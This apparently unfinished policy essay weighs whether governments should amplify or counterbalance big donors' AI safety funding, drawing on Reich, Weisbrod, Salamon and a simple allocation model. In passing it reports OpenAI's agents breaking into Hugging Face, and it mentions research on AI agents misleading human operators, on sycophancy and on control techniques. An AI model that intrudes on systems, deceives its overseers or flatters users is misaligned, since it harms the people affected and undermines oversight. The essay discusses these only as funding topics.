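Reich starts out suspicious of foundations because voters can't remove the people who run them, customers can't take their business elsewhere, and taxpayers subsidise them. Tax relief on charitable giving cost the US Treasury an estimated $53.7 billion in 2011. He finds "discovery" the most convincing justification for having such institutions in a democracy.

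A democracy may agree on an aim, such as better schools, without knowing how to achieve it. Finding out takes experiments, some of which will take years and fail. Companies have to show investors quarterly results, and politicians have to show voters something before the next election. A foundation answers to neither group, so it can wait years for results. The state or private firms can then scale up the experiments that work, and society at least learns something from those that fail.

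The argument holds only if the foundation takes risks that others won't and somebody evaluates the results. The aim should also be one the public shares, and citizens or their representatives must be free to reject the idea. Reich also thinks a foundation should want to pass its successes on, because even the largest foundation is small beside a rich state.

AI safety meets the condition about risk well, because the subject seemed eccentric when Coefficient began funding it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, recalled in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that the probability was low but the outcome could be enormous, and said that the early bets had "aged really well". He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to deny that he and his colleagues took the possibility of dangerous AI agents seriously before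 most governments did.

Evaluation is a much bigger problem. If a foundation pays for a new kind of preschool, researchers can compare the children who attend with those who don't. They have no comparable way to find out whether a control technique has prevented an AI catastrophe. Donors have found that some directions produce interesting papers and usable tools, but this doesn't show that those directions work.

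In *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, his reply to critics in Boston Review, Reich called the Gates Foundation's $3 billion a year "puny" beside the $350 billion or more that American companies and the federal government spent annually on research and development. In AI safety, by contrast, the donor is much larger than the public grant programmes and is scaling up its own discoveries. This could mean that governments have a lot of catching up to do, or that the donor's experiments already have the funding they need to grow.

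Critics have asked whether a democracy needs rich people to do its experimenting. Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, suggested grants open to any citizen, with juries or lotteries choosing the winners. Reich replied that the NSF already did something similar, and that politics could interfere with such grants, as when the US Senate voted to end nearly all of the agency's funding for political science.

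Reich answered "I don't know" to the question of whether foundations actually deliver discovery. He was defending the existence of foundations, and his argument doesn't oblige a government to adopt what they find. A government can treat the donors' projects as a list of candidates and decide that most aren't worth scaling.

### Tests that governments took from donors

Coefficient Giving cites two sets of tests among its examples of successful discovery. It funded Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, to create Cybench, which tests AI systems on puzzles from hacking competitions. It also supported LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills. Coefficient says that national AI safety institutes have adopted both, and that evaluators use them to check leading models for dangerous abilities before release. It also says that the UK AI Security Institute now does the kind of control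 research that Redwood Research pioneered.

This is close to what Reich had in mind. A donor paid for something that no company had much reason to build for its rivals, and officials could use it without starting from nothing. A shared test also lets two governments compare results on the same model.

A critic can object that adoption shows the donor's influence and is weak evidence of the test's quality. The objection has some force, because the same donor helped train the people who might adopt it. Coefficient funds BlueDot's courses, and some former students now work at the UK institute. It also supports MATS, a research training programme some of whose graduates have gone into the US government. Berger told Smith that regulators could later hire the kind of experts who work at donor-funded organisations.

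Donors can also fund advocacy. Boston Review's *Policy Advocates* notes that American law bars foundations from most lobbying but is less strict with the charities they fund. So a foundation could in principle pay one group to develop a test and another to tell legislators that such tests are useful.

Reich replies to such worries that the discovery argument calls for policy innovations that "win the approval of citizens and public officials." This addresses legitimacy, because if officials examined Cybench and chose to use it when they were free to refuse, nobody forced a donor's preference on the public. But officials can freely approve a bad test, so their approval is evidence of quality only to the extent that they knew enough to reject a bad one and had alternatives.

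A specialised institute's use of Cybench is some evidence that the test is sound, because its staff run the test themselves and would probably notice if the puzzles were broken or absurdly easy. They would find it much harder to notice if high scores failed to predict real attacks. The evidence would be stronger if institutes had compared Cybench with rival tests or had a record of dropping donor-funded tools that disappointed them. A government that wants to build on such tests therefore has a good reason to fund evaluation science first. Otherwise it may spend a lot of money repeating tests that don't measure the danger.

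### The Green Revolution

Reich lists the Green Revolution among the greatest accomplishments of American foundations. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation began a programme with the Mexican government to raise crop yields. Its wheat breeders, led by Norman Borlaug, eventually developed short, sturdy plants that, with enough water and fertiliser, could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. In 1960 the Rockefeller and Ford foundations set up a rice institute in the Philippines.

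Getting the seeds into millions of fields required governments. India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966. It also subsidised fertiliser and guaranteed farmers a price for their grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. In 1971 governments, foundations and international agencies formed a group, now called CGIAR, to fund the research centres together.

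This is about as good an example of amplifying as there is. The state complemented the philanthropic work by guaranteeing the price of wheat across India, which no foundation could have done. Without a reliable price, many farmers would have been foolish to spend money on fertiliser.

But governments also scaled up the choices built into the original research. The new varieties did best on irrigated land. Farmers in dry regions, many of them poor, gained much less at first, as did farmers in much of Africa, where people depended more on crops such as sorghum, millet and cassava. In Punjab, farmers pumped so much groundwater that the water table fell. The programme measured success by grain per hectare, which doesn't account for groundwater depletion or for farmers who can't afford a pump.

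The handover, though, allowed public money to fill some of the gaps in the foundations' programme after first enlarging it. In 1972, a year after governments joined in, the new group established a centre in India for the crops of dry regions, including sorghum and millet.

It is harder to tell whether an AI safety test works than whether a new wheat variety does. An Indian farmer could see within a season whether the seed was good, so a bad variety was unlikely to be planted twice, however influential its backers. An AI safety institute could use a weak test for years without finding out, so governments should be more careful about scaling up AI safety research than they needed to be with wheat.

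### Is the agenda still short of money?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving asked more donors to join it in funding AI safety. It estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security.

The 20 to 1 ratio of climate giving to AI safety giving is no longer safe to cite. If Manifund's rough total of $1.85 billion for 2026 is right and climate giving has stayed the same, the ratio is now between 5 and 8 to 1. This estimate is crude because the two totals count different things.

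The ratio is weak evidence because it compares whole budgets, but Coefficient also made a claim about marginal returns. It said it could usually recommend grants to other donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its main source of money. Some of this advantage came from who the other donor was. Some conservative policy groups weren't a good fit for Good Ventures, and right-of-centre groups benefit from right-of-centre funders. Many grantees also wanted only a minority of their money to come from a single source, so a dollar from someone else could let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

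A government can't count on the same advantage. Ministers would have trouble explaining a grant to a partisan think tank, and a group that lobbies the state loses some credibility if the state funds it. In September 2026, *Open Thread 451* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with this community, told small donors that billionaires had "most of the obvious things covered". The exceptions it gave were some partisan organisations and political candidates, which are among the least suitable recipients of public money. A technical laboratory that wants to depend less on Coefficient could still benefit from a government grant.

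Much more private money may be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. That promise was worth $112 billion when the company listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. It was worth $37.8 billion in March, when the company was valued at $380 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The money is for every cause the founders care about, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But if the founders spent 1 per cent of the $112 billion on AI safety each year, they would match what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

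People are harder to find than money. The Counterfactual estimates that the field has roughly 30 to 60 grantmakers. Three investigators on Coefficient's technical safety team handled $140 million of grants in 2025, or about $47 million each. The essay argues that the few thousand people who work on AI risk couldn't absorb billions of dollars in research funding, and it proposes spending the money on films, advertising and political campaigns instead. That conclusion helps the essay's case for campaigning, but it is also consistent with what Coefficient says about its own shortage of staff.

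Some evidence points the other way. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, wrote that his team had tripled its staff and its grants in a year while the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If he is right, the marginal return had not fallen much by the end of 2025. But he was judging his own team's choices, and he wrote before most of the growth of 2026. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025), a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, described struggling to find worthy applicants in 2021 but seeing more good ones than the fund could support by 2025.

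In response to the worry that the field can't absorb more money, Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than money in two years, and that a larger field will make better use of the coming donations. It is giving Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity. This shows that established groups can grow when a donor pushes them to, although no one will know for a while whether the extra work is as good.

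The claim that the agenda is short of money was reasonable in October 2025 but now looks doubtful, at least for well-known laboratories. A government that just gives them more money will often be funding work that a donor would have funded a few months later.

Public funders could also amplify philanthropy's agenda by easing the shortage of people. Coefficient is struggling to hire people to judge proposals, while research councils already have systems for judging hundreds of them, like the one behind Britain's systemic safety grants. Most academic reviewers know less about AI risk than Coefficient's specialists and are usually slower, but they can consider an unknown mathematician at a provincial university whom a busy grantmaker would never meet. A government could also fund doctoral places to train more researchers instead of competing for existing ones.

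### What the state can bring besides money

Long-term budgets are the most doubtful of the state's supposed advantages. In *Venture Capital Has Lessons for Government and Philanthropy*, Khanduja and Buck credit American science agencies with decades-long research programmes, and with particle accelerators and national laboratories that needed huge amounts of public money. Reich, by contrast, expects foundations to be patient and elected officials to be in a hurry.

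They may be describing different parts of the state. A national laboratory outlasts many ministers, while a single spending review can end a new grant scheme. Public AI safety bodies are so far closer to the grant scheme. The Alignment Project's promised second round did not open on schedule. Leicht's *The Flood* described the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as "embattled" in July 2026. A draft bill in Congress would strengthen and fund the center, but as part of a bargain that exempts the AI industry from many state laws. Berger says the government institutes have also struggled to keep staff.

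Donors' money isn't secure either. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz were close to giving at a rate that would spend down their fortune. Much of the new money is in AI company shares. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if those shares lose value, the budget for examining AI companies will shrink too.

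Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked colleagues how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One got an estimate of 10 per cent from an AI model but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that safety funding would be worth much less in that world, presumably because progress in AI would have slowed. Even so, the systems already in use would remain. A government could cheaply protect certain research groups by promising now to fund them if their donors' money ran out, although that promise would be only as reliable as the government making it.

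Access to company models is a more convincing advantage, though donors' grantees sometimes get it too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, another organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to TNW, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. But they were there at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI could choose someone more agreeable next time. A government can pass a law giving its inspectors a right to enter.

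Secure facilities matter for a narrower set of questions, mainly those that require tests using classified information about weapons. A donor could pay for a secure building but could not buy permission to see that information.

Legal powers have no private substitute. The Counterfactual argues that without legislation every technical advance in safety is effectively optional for companies. That is a little too strong, because companies adopt some safeguards to please customers or protect their reputations. But a test for dangerous abilities is far more useful if a company has to act on a bad result. A law requiring this would raise the value of research that donors have already funded, and passing it would cost very little compared with a large grant programme. The main expense would be hiring engineers good enough to enforce it and paying them enough to stay. A government could therefore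 greatly amplify the donors' agenda without giving any grants to the laboratories they support.

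## Why should public money go to what the dominant donors neglect?

A government that passed such a law would still have a research budget to spend. People who want that budget to counterweight donors' priorities make two arguments. The first is that important AI work is going unfunded and is good enough to deserve money. This argument fails if someone else already pays for the work or if the work is poor. The second is that a few rich donors shouldn't decide by default what the public learns about a technology that affects everybody. This argument would apply even if the donors had chosen perfectly.

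### Neglected by whom?

Other funders sometimes support subjects that the dominant donors neglect. A government that compares its plans only with Coefficient Giving's grants could therefore duplicate work that the Ford Foundation already funds.

The dominant donors seem to spend little on sociotechnical research. Coefficient's grantmaking headings allow for some of it, for instance in proposals for company policy, but its biggest recent grants went to alignment, control and data on AI progress. Other foundations, such as MacArthur, fill part of the gap, though much of Humanity AI's money goes to organising and advocacy. The biggest uncertainty is how much the research councils spend on it through ordinary grants, which nobody labels as AI safety money. We can therefore be fairly confident that the dominant donors neglect this research, but not that all funders do.

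Whether anyone pays for near-term harm research depends a lot on who suffers the harm. Companies do some of this research themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers on large-scale risks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The biggest group, 31 papers, was about making better use of human feedback in training. But the paper notes that some of this training also makes chatbots less likely to offend users, which protects a company's reputation. Banks have a similar reason to pay for research on cloned voices, since they lose money to fraud. A woman whose job application was rejected by software is in a weaker position, because she isn't the software company's customer and may not know that a machine read her CV.

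Lazar and Nelson complained in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that the big AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems while reportedly investing heavily in AI safety. The companies may have rebuilt those teams since.

Some public and charitable money goes to research on people in the job applicant's position. The NSF and MacArthur supported a May 2023 workshop of 53 people, about half of them computing researchers and half advocates for, or members of, communities that AI systems had harmed. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) describes what the participants wanted to change. Researchers said that the NSF could easily pay students but had more restrictions on paying community partners who were neither students nor academics. One speaker was a community organiser whose team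 maps the technology the United States uses against illegal immigration. Under such rules, someone like that could do much of the work on a project and receive little of the grant. The funding gap in this strand therefore comes partly from restrictions on who can be paid, and a bigger budget under the same rules wouldn't close it.

Evaluation science is the hard case because the dominant donors pay for many tests, including Cybench and LAB-Bench, and say they value some research on the tests themselves. It is much less clear how much they spend on finding out whether a high score on Cybench means that a model could break into a real company. Neither Coefficient's total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding nor Delaney and colleagues' categories separate building tests from studying what their scores mean. Delaney and colleagues' count of nine company papers on "safety evaluations",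 meaning assessments of whether a system has dangerous abilities, would presumably have included any paper showing that such an assessment was worthless.

Some research on validity does get done. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites recent papers on whether language-model benchmarks measure what they are meant to and on the problems with trials that measure how much AI helps people. DARPA wants more such work under AI Forge. But few funders have a strong motive to pay for it. A company would rather pass a test than learn that the test was too easy. A donor who commissioned a test has some interest in protecting its reputation, although Coefficient once gave a prize to a paper that criticized Coefficient's own thinking. A government institute that uses the test to advise ministers has more reason to find out whether it is valid, because the institute will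 get much of the blame if a model passes and then helps someone attack a hospital. This is a reason to spend public money on evaluation science even if donors turn out to spend quite a lot on it.

Neglect can also end quickly. In their 2024 count, Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling untrusted AI systems. They warned that they couldn't see unpublished work, and they had already corrected an earlier version in which faulty code left out relevant papers. Since then, Coefficient has promised Redwood Research a large grant, and DARPA has made control a priority of AI Forge. A government that had started a long programme on control in response to the count would now be funding work that other major funders also support.

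### Research on people

Many of the neglected questions can only be answered by studying people. The same is true of some questions about catastrophe, such as whether a chatbot makes an amateur more dangerous. Bo and colleagues studied why researchers in AI safety and ethics so rarely study people. They surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, and interviewed 17 of them. Thirty-two of the respondents did technical work, 26 did sociotechnical research, 25 worked on governance and 10 on normative questions.

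In every discipline, respondents valued research with human subjects more than they practised it. They also rated methods for dealing with four risks, including the erosion of people's skills and human extinction. For serious present risks, sociotechnical researchers rated studies with people 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, and it shrank by another 0.33 points for future risks. Subtracting both from 0.74 leaves technical researchers with a preference of only 0.09 points when a risk is serious but lies in the future, which is how respondents saw extinction.

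Their view is understandable, since nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. But researchers can test in a laboratory whether a human operator notices that an AI agent is misleading her, and some control techniques may depend on the answer.

Respondents also scored barriers to human research from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time scored highest, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. These scores didn't differ significantly between disciplines. So lack of funding is an obstacle, but a grant would help most if it also freed up time, for example by paying someone to recruit participants.

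Research costs can differ greatly between projects. One interviewee lost a major grant and couldn't carry out a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. The ratio of 300 to 1 is a poor basis for planning, because it compares one ambitious project with one person's guess, which presumably leaves out salaries. Two other interviewees said their laboratories gave them enough support, and another, who helps review grant applications, had seen funders becoming more open to sociotechnical research.

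Some of the barriers have little to do with money. One PhD student said their adviser just wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve artificial general intelligence. The student planned to include the questions that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee, who worked in a highly theoretical group, avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would think she was only there because she was a woman.

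Bo and colleagues argue that funders add to the problem through the wording of their calls, because a call for technical work discourages people from even writing human-centred proposals. They give OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK's Alignment Project as examples. This is their interpretation, and calls weren't among the barriers that respondents rated. It is plausible, because the British call on systemic safety drew more than 300 applications, many presumably from people who wouldn't have answered a call on alignment. But the Alignment Project did attract economists, so a technical title doesn't put everyone off. A funder could test this cheaply by describing the same programme in two ways to two similar groups of universities and comparing the proposals.

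The sample probably leans towards people who already like human research. Bo and colleagues probably like it too, since they have all done it themselves. They point out that the gap between disciplines would have looked wider if the missing sceptics had taken part. By the same reasoning, the field as a whole is probably less keen on human research than their respondents were.

### Is the unfunded work any good?

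Some work may go unfunded because it is weak. Perhaps donors have looked at research on AI's social effects and found vague questions, small samples and no way to act on the answers. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees described existing trials of how people interact with AI as badly designed and poorly controlled, and another said that some human studies don't answer their research questions.

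How much a government can learn from a donor's refusal depends on whether the donor read the proposal. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposals on some subject are good. If a donor's staff read all 100 and fund 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the weak ones, they reject 6 good proposals and 56 weak ones, so only about one rejected proposal in ten is good. If the staff read none of them, all 100 go unfunded, and 30 per cent of those are good.

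Coefficient's Project Tailwind would automatically screen out a proposal to study hiring software, so we can't judge the study's quality by the fact that Tailwind didn't fund it. There is more reason to doubt a paper on test validity that Coefficient's specialists read and turned down, though it isn't necessarily bad.

Many social questions about AI are narrow enough to answer, though a critic could also object that they are intractable because people will still be arguing about them in twenty years. The objection holds for some, such as what AI will do to democracy, because we can't compare our world with one without AI. Bo and colleagues give explainable AI as an example of a narrower question. Researchers built tools to show people why a model had reached its decision, assuming this would help them work with the model. When other researchers tested this, they found that explanations could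 make people rely on the AI too much and make worse decisions. An early study of a few hundred users might have saved the field a lot of engineering.

Researchers have also run large experiments on emotional reliance on chatbots and on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. These experiments are better evidence of tractability than a list of good questions. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes research areas that different camps all want studied, but researchers can agree that a question is worth studying long before anyone knows how to answer it.

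Delaney and colleagues say that their count of papers can't identify good funding opportunities on its own. A funder would also have to ask whether the approach is promising, whether it has other benefits, whether it could do harm, and whether the institution is well placed to support it. For example, a proposal to detect bias in hiring software is promising because researchers can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. The results might also help people who test other systems for hidden behaviour. The work could do harm if companies learn to pass this audit while discriminating in ways it doesn't detect. A government is well placed to support the work because it can compel companies to give access and its courts can use the findings. A proposal on voice cloning might do just as well on most of these questions but worse on harm, if publishing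 the method would teach fraudsters how to clone voices.

A funder can also learn from its own competitions whether a larger budget would pay for good research. In the British systemic safety programme, outside reviewers kept 82 applications and the institute funded 20, so 62 passed the first cut and received nothing. If the reviewers thought most of the 62 were worth funding, money was the constraint. If quality dropped sharply after the twentieth, a larger budget would have bought worse research. For less certain ideas, the funder could pay for a six-month pilot and agree beforehand which result would end the project.

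Public funders shouldn't demand much more certainty than the donors did. Many of Coefficient's first grants in AI safety would probably have failed a strict test of tractability. Delaney and colleagues think that when success would matter enough, funders should often back projects that will probably fail. Public funders should make the same allowance for neglected work, as long as someone can say what success would look like.

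### Donor power

Reich objects to more than foundations' lack of accountability. In an interview quoted in *Against Big Philanthropy*, he called big philanthropy "a plutocratic voice in our democracy" that serves its donors' preferences and can do so forever. His point about donors' preferences fits Coefficient much better than his point about permanence, which hardly applies given how fast Tuna and Moskovitz are now giving.

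According to a summary of Reich's book *Just Giving*, giving by ordinary people should spread out power over public goods such as science. AI safety seems to fall short of this standard, because one foundation, Coefficient, supplies more than half of the field's charitable money. But Reich sets foundations a different aim, discovery, so Coefficient's size alone is not a fault under his theory.

He also defends foundations on the ground of pluralism, but in this argument they are the counterweight to government. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to Reich, explains the idea as foundations balancing government orthodoxy by funding a variety of public goods. In AI safety the donors came first, and there was barely a government orthodoxy to balance. If a government now adopts the donors' agenda, the donors no longer offer much of an alternative to government, and this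 defence of their power gets weaker.

Saunders-Hastings's suggestion of grants open to any citizen poses a problem for both of Reich's defences. If juries or lotteries could allocate public money to varied experiments, it is hard to see why being rich should entitle anyone to choose which experiments are funded. Taken this far, the criticism would apply even if all of Coefficient's grants were excellent, because it is about who chooses the grants.

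As the UK put £100 million into its Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute, Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, a sociologist, argued that the technical agenda for AI safety was already inadequate. They said that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI, including potential ones. If they are right, even a minister who cares only about catastrophe should pay for research on institutions, which is policy (c).

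Nelson has also argued for a broad definition of AI safety. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the mixing of terms "totally absurd". He sees an obvious difference between a threat to civilisation and how many women in headscarves appear when someone asks for a picture of a car mechanic. He is right that these are different problems, but that doesn't settle which of them needs public money. More interestingly, he also argues that the people who want the broad definition are very good at navigating bureaucracies. If so, public funding meant as a counterweight could just transfer influence from a few donors to a few people skilled at getting onto committees.

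In December 2023, leaders of the US House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its plans for funding AI safety research. According to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023), they worried about how NIST was carrying out its mandate and how research from groups like RAND might influence it. RAND had advised on the executive order that gave NIST its task, and DailyAI describes RAND as having deep ties to technology billionaires and others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available.

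Coefficient, a dominant donor, has funded RAND, so it had a route to influence a federal agency through the think tank and an executive order. That doesn't show that RAND's advice was bad or that Coefficient dictated it.

Two months after the letter, three of its signers, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, joined three colleagues in asking for an extra $10 million to set up NIST's new AI safety institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). This suggests that they objected to how NIST was going about the work, not to public funding for AI safety. An agency could answer such a complaint with open competitions and independent reviewers while still funding research on catastrophic risks.

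Arguing directly from donor power to a counterweight has a problem, because a government that funds only what donors neglect still lets them set its agenda. Suppose donors fund alignment and control, so a government funds research on discrimination and fraud instead. If the donors took up fraud, the government would have to drop it, and if they dropped control, the government would have to consider funding it. A government that made up its own mind might fund both fraud and control. After a proper public debate, voters might even decide that preventing catastrophe should come first, and it would be odd to overrule them because donors had already reached the same conclusion.

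Venkatasubramanian and colleagues suggest changes in procedure that don't refer to the donors. They say funding agencies should ask affected communities for advice when writing calls for proposals and choosing review panels, and should allow extra time for researchers to build relationships with community partners. This would give some power to people who are neither rich nor professors. The agency would still have to decide whose advice to take, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues warn that people within any group differ.

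Governments also have preferences. Stevens's office presented the $10 million request as a way to secure American leadership in AI, and a minister who has to justify a safety budget in those terms may find it easier to fund work that helps domestic companies than work that embarrasses them. A researcher who studies discrimination by a government's benefits software could find it much easier to get funding from a private donor.

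### Government failure and voluntary failure

In *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972), the economist Burton Weisbrod offered an explanation of why governments leave gaps for donors to fill. He imagined seven voters who want different amounts of a public good. They split the cost of each unit equally and choose the amount by majority vote. The middle voter gets the amount he wants, while three voters get more than they want and three get less.

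Let b(q) be the value that a voter puts on one more unit when there are already q units. If the government provides Q units and the voter would have liked a larger number q\*, her loss is

∫ (b(q) − P) dq, taken from Q to q\*.

For example, say voter 1 wants one unit, voter 2 wants two, and so on up to seven. The government provides four. If the value of a further unit falls steadily by £1 for each unit already provided, voter 5 loses 50p and voter 7 loses £4.50. Voter 7 loses nine times as much as voter 5 but has the same single vote.

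She can move, set up a local government with voters 5 and 6, or buy a private substitute, as a shipowner might buy radar if there is no lighthouse. None of these will protect her from an AI catastrophe. Her remaining option is to join a voluntary organisation that provides more of the good, which fairly describes what Tallinn and Moskovitz did.

Weisbrod expected voluntary groups to provide a new public good before governments do, because people start wanting it at different times and a majority will at first vote for none. In sixteenth-century England, when the government provided very little, charities paid for schools, hospitals, fire-fighting equipment and the cleaning of harbours. Philanthropists likewise funded AI safety research outside the AI companies before governments did.

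On this theory the donors are correcting the government, but there is also a case for amplifying their work. The middle voter wouldn't pay the full price of a fifth unit, but he would benefit somewhat from it. He might therefore vote with voters 5, 6 and 7 to subsidise the voluntary organisation.

But voters can add to what the government provides only if they have money. The woman the hiring software turned down may want research on it as badly as Moskovitz wants research on alignment, but she can't endow a foundation. Weisbrod's theory explains the gaps that governments leave, but we need a different theory to explain the ones left by donors.

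In *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation*, the nonprofit scholar Lester Salamon and his co-author Stefan Toepler (2015) explain that a few committed people can start a charity fairly easily, while a government has to gather information, persuade officials and pass laws before it can act. Charities therefore often respond first to a new problem. But they also have four typical weaknesses, which Salamon called voluntary failures, and each corresponds to something that governments do well.

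| Voluntary failure | What it means | Possible example in AI safety | The government's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | Gifts are too small or too unreliable | Budgets that depend on the price of AI company shares | Taxation |
| Particularism | Donors favour some groups and leave out others | Little money for research on discrimination | Concern for equal treatment |
| Paternalism | Help is a gift that nobody has a right to | People harmed by a system can't demand an investigation | Rights set out in law |
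| Amateurism | Volunteers lack professional skills | New grantmakers who can't judge technical proposals | Quality standards and money for trained staff |

Insufficiency is a reason to amplify philanthropy, while particularism is a reason to counterweight it, but a minister can't use Salamon's theory to judge which is the worse problem in AI safety. He developed it to explain why governments and nonprofits work together so much, mostly in social services, where government usually pays more. By the late 1980s, American nonprofits were getting about four times as much from government as from private giving. His charge of amateurism doesn't fit Coefficient's specialists well. Particularism also works differently in research, because published findings can help people anywhere, whereas a clinic in one town does little for people in the next.

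Salamon and Toepler also describe the weaknesses of the state. Large bureaucracies can be slow, inefficient and unresponsive, and governments often lack the skills for complicated problems, so they pay other organisations to act for them. Those organisations then gain much of the power to decide. When a government guarantees loans, for example, bank staff choose the borrowers and bring their own priorities to the choice. The same could happen if a government let donor-funded groups distribute its money for alignment, or advocacy groups distribute its money for research on discrimination. To avoid this, the government would need its own staff who know enough to turn down a bad proposal from either.

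## How does the best choice depend on what other funders do?

A government with staff like that would still have to divide its budget between catastrophic-risk work and work that the dominant donors neglect. The best division depends on how much money each already has and on whether donors will change their grants in response. A simple model shows how much each factor matters, though its numbers are invented.

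### Filling the gap

Let C be everyone's total spending on catastrophic-risk work and N everyone's total spending on neglected work, in millions of pounds. Suppose the value of all this research is

V = a ln(C) + (1 − a) ln(N)

With a logarithm, each doubling of a budget does the same amount of good, so an extra million does much more in a field that has 10 million than in one that has 90 million. The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for people who care more about catastrophic-risk work or expect more from it. It isn't the probability of a catastrophe.

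Donors give 90 to C and 10 to N, and the government has 50 to spend. If it gives g to C and the rest to N, the totals are 90 + g and 60 − g. The government can't improve on its split once the marginal return is the same in both fields, which happens when

a/(90 + g) = (1 − a)/(60 − g)

Solving this gives g = 150a − 90. A share a of the 150 million total should go to C, which already has 90 million, so the government provides the difference. If a is 0.6 or less, C already has enough, and the government gives all 50 million to N. If a is at least about 0.93, C needs 50 million or more, and the government gives everything to C. If a is 0.8, the government gives 30 million to C and 20 million to N, which brings their totals to 120 million and 30 million.

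A minister who sets a at 0.8 thinks that catastrophic-risk work deserves four times as much money as neglected work. But she should spend her first million on neglected work, where the marginal return is 0.02 (0.2/10), compared with about 0.009 (0.8/90) for catastrophic-risk work. She should start with catastrophic-risk work only if a is above 0.9, the share that donors already give it. So two people can agree that catastrophic risk matters most and still disagree about where public money should go, because only one of them thinks donors already give it too large a share.

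The smaller the government's budget, the more likely it is that all of it should go to either N or C. If a is 0.8, the government's first 12.5 million should go to N, so a programme of 5 million should be a pure counterweight. If a is 0.95, the same programme should only amplify, giving everything to C. Individual public grant programmes are so small beside Coefficient Giving's budget that they are closer to the 5 million case than the 50 million one.

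If a is 0.8 and there is 50 million to spend, putting it all into N does as much damage as losing 13 million of the 150 million, and putting it all into C does as much as losing 14 million.

The logarithm favours the counterweight because it makes the first pounds in an almost empty field extremely valuable. If returns fall more slowly, so that V = a√C + (1 − a)√N, and a is 0.8, then C should get 16 times as much as N, and the government should give all 50 to C. Nobody has measured which curve better fits AI safety research. It might fit neither, since the first million could achieve nothing if setting up a laboratory takes three million.

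### Complements and doubts

In the formula with logarithms, spending more on C has no effect on the marginal return on N, so the two kinds of work are neither economic complements nor substitutes. To make them complements, let

V = 1/(a/C + (1 − a)/N)

Now the smaller budget limits what the larger one can achieve. If a is 0.8 and N is 10, even unlimited spending on C couldn't raise V above 50. The best ratio of C to N is √(a/(1 − a)), which is 2 when a is 0.8. The government should therefore give 10 to C and 40 to N, bringing the totals to 100 and 50.

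Complementarity strengthens the case for some neglected work much more than for the rest. A study of whether biological weapons tests predict real attacks makes those tests more useful, so this formula applies to it. The formula mostly doesn't apply to a study of discrimination by hiring software, unless the study's methods also reveal hidden behaviour in other systems. Complementarity is therefore a good argument for policy (c), funding neglected work within catastrophic risk, but a weak one for policy (d), funding work on other risks.

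A minister who is unsure of a and has to decide once and for all should use its average, because in the original formula V rises in a straight line as a rises. Suppose she thinks a is equally likely to be 0.6, in which case all 50 should go to N, or 1, in which case all 50 should go to C. The average is 0.8, so she should give 30 to C and 20 to N, just as she would if she were certain that a was 0.8.

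Her doubt changes the answer if she can learn more before spending everything. Knowing the true value of *a* in advance would be worth as much to her as adding 21 million to the government's budget of 50 million, with the extra money divided between the two fields in the same proportions. Research could settle some of the factual part of *a*, such as whether a control technique still works when a model is trying to defeat it. It can't settle the part that depends on values, such as how to compare a small chance of disaster with a daily injustice. A government in serious doubt should fund such research early and avoid ten-year commitments for the rest of its budget.

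### Donors who move their money

So far, the donors' allocation has been fixed. Suppose instead that they control 100 million and want 90 per cent of all money, public and private, to go to C, which would be 135 million of the 150 million total.

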